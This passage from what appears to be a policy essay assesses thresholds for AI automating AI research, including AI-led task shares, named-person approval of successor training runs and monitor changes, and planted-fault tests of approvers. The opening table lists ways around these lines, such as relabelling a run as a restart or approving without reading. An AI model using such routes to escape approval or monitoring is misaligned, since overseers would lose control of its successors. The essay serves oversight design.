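| AI leads half of research and development | Moderate, if outsiders rate the tasks | Redefine the tasks, or add token check-ins so that "leads" becomes "collaborates" |
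| A named person approves each training run for a successor and each change to the monitors | High on who approves | Call a new run a restart, or approve without reading |

A doubling in speed is close to what people fear, but the argument over Anthropic's figures shows that a laboratory can stay near that line for a long time without agreement that it has crossed it. A limit on the share of work that AI leads would give earlier warning. If Claude's share kept rising by about four points a month, it would pass 50% around February 2027, though six months of data can't support much of a forecast. The share can also depend on how tasks are categorized. If an index gave equal weight to each of the 378 narrowest task categories in Anthropic's index, Claude would lead about 98 of them, or 26%. Splitting 50 of the other categories in two would lower that share to 23% with no change in the work.

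*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than to people. Accountants could calculate that share easily, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, and they are better suited to triggering outside review than to setting a point at which all work must stop.

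Approval by a named person is the best place to stop, because a computing cluster can block acts that lack it. The cluster could refuse to start any run above a set size, including a restart, unless two people outside the research team release it. This closes the first way around the line but not the second. To address the second, an outside evaluator could plant faults in some proposals and count how many the approvers catch. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic already plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices and track key measures, so it could give them this task too.

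### A conditional verdict

The laboratories' steps so far look defensible if people who understand the work still decide what to train and reviewers still catch dangerous changes. Published evidence supports the first condition fairly well, but there is almost none on the second. On that evidence, delegating code-writing and well-specified experiments has been reasonable, but a laboratory should refuse to let AI systems approve their successors' training or changes to their own monitors. It should refuse even if a rival doesn't, because refusing would slow its work only slightly and a mistake there could be impossible to undo.

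Some findings would make the verdict stricter. If approvers caught 70% of planted faults this year and 40% next year, the first steps would already have gone too far, however fast research was moving. The same would be true if experienced staff could no longer explain why a training run had used its settings. If outside evaluators confirmed over two consecutive quarters that AI had doubled the speed of research, that would be a reason to stop increasing the share of research that AI leads until safety work had caught up. Anthropic gave about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in one sampled week in July. It cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of safety effort, so evaluators would also need to look at results.

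Other findings would justify handing over more. A classifier did far better than people in the planted-command test, which suggests that human approval is not always safer. If an automated reviewer built by a different developer consistently caught more planted faults than people did, including faults spread over many small changes, a laboratory could reasonably let it make the first decision and have people handle appeals. The laboratory would also need to show that it could return to human approval within days.

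A verifiable slowdown by several laboratories would also make the case for pausing the whole chain much stronger, because a laboratory that stopped would lose less of its position and reduce everyone's risk by more. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy. If the report concludes that the company has crossed its research threshold, the public will find out whether crossing it leads to any action beyond further reporting.
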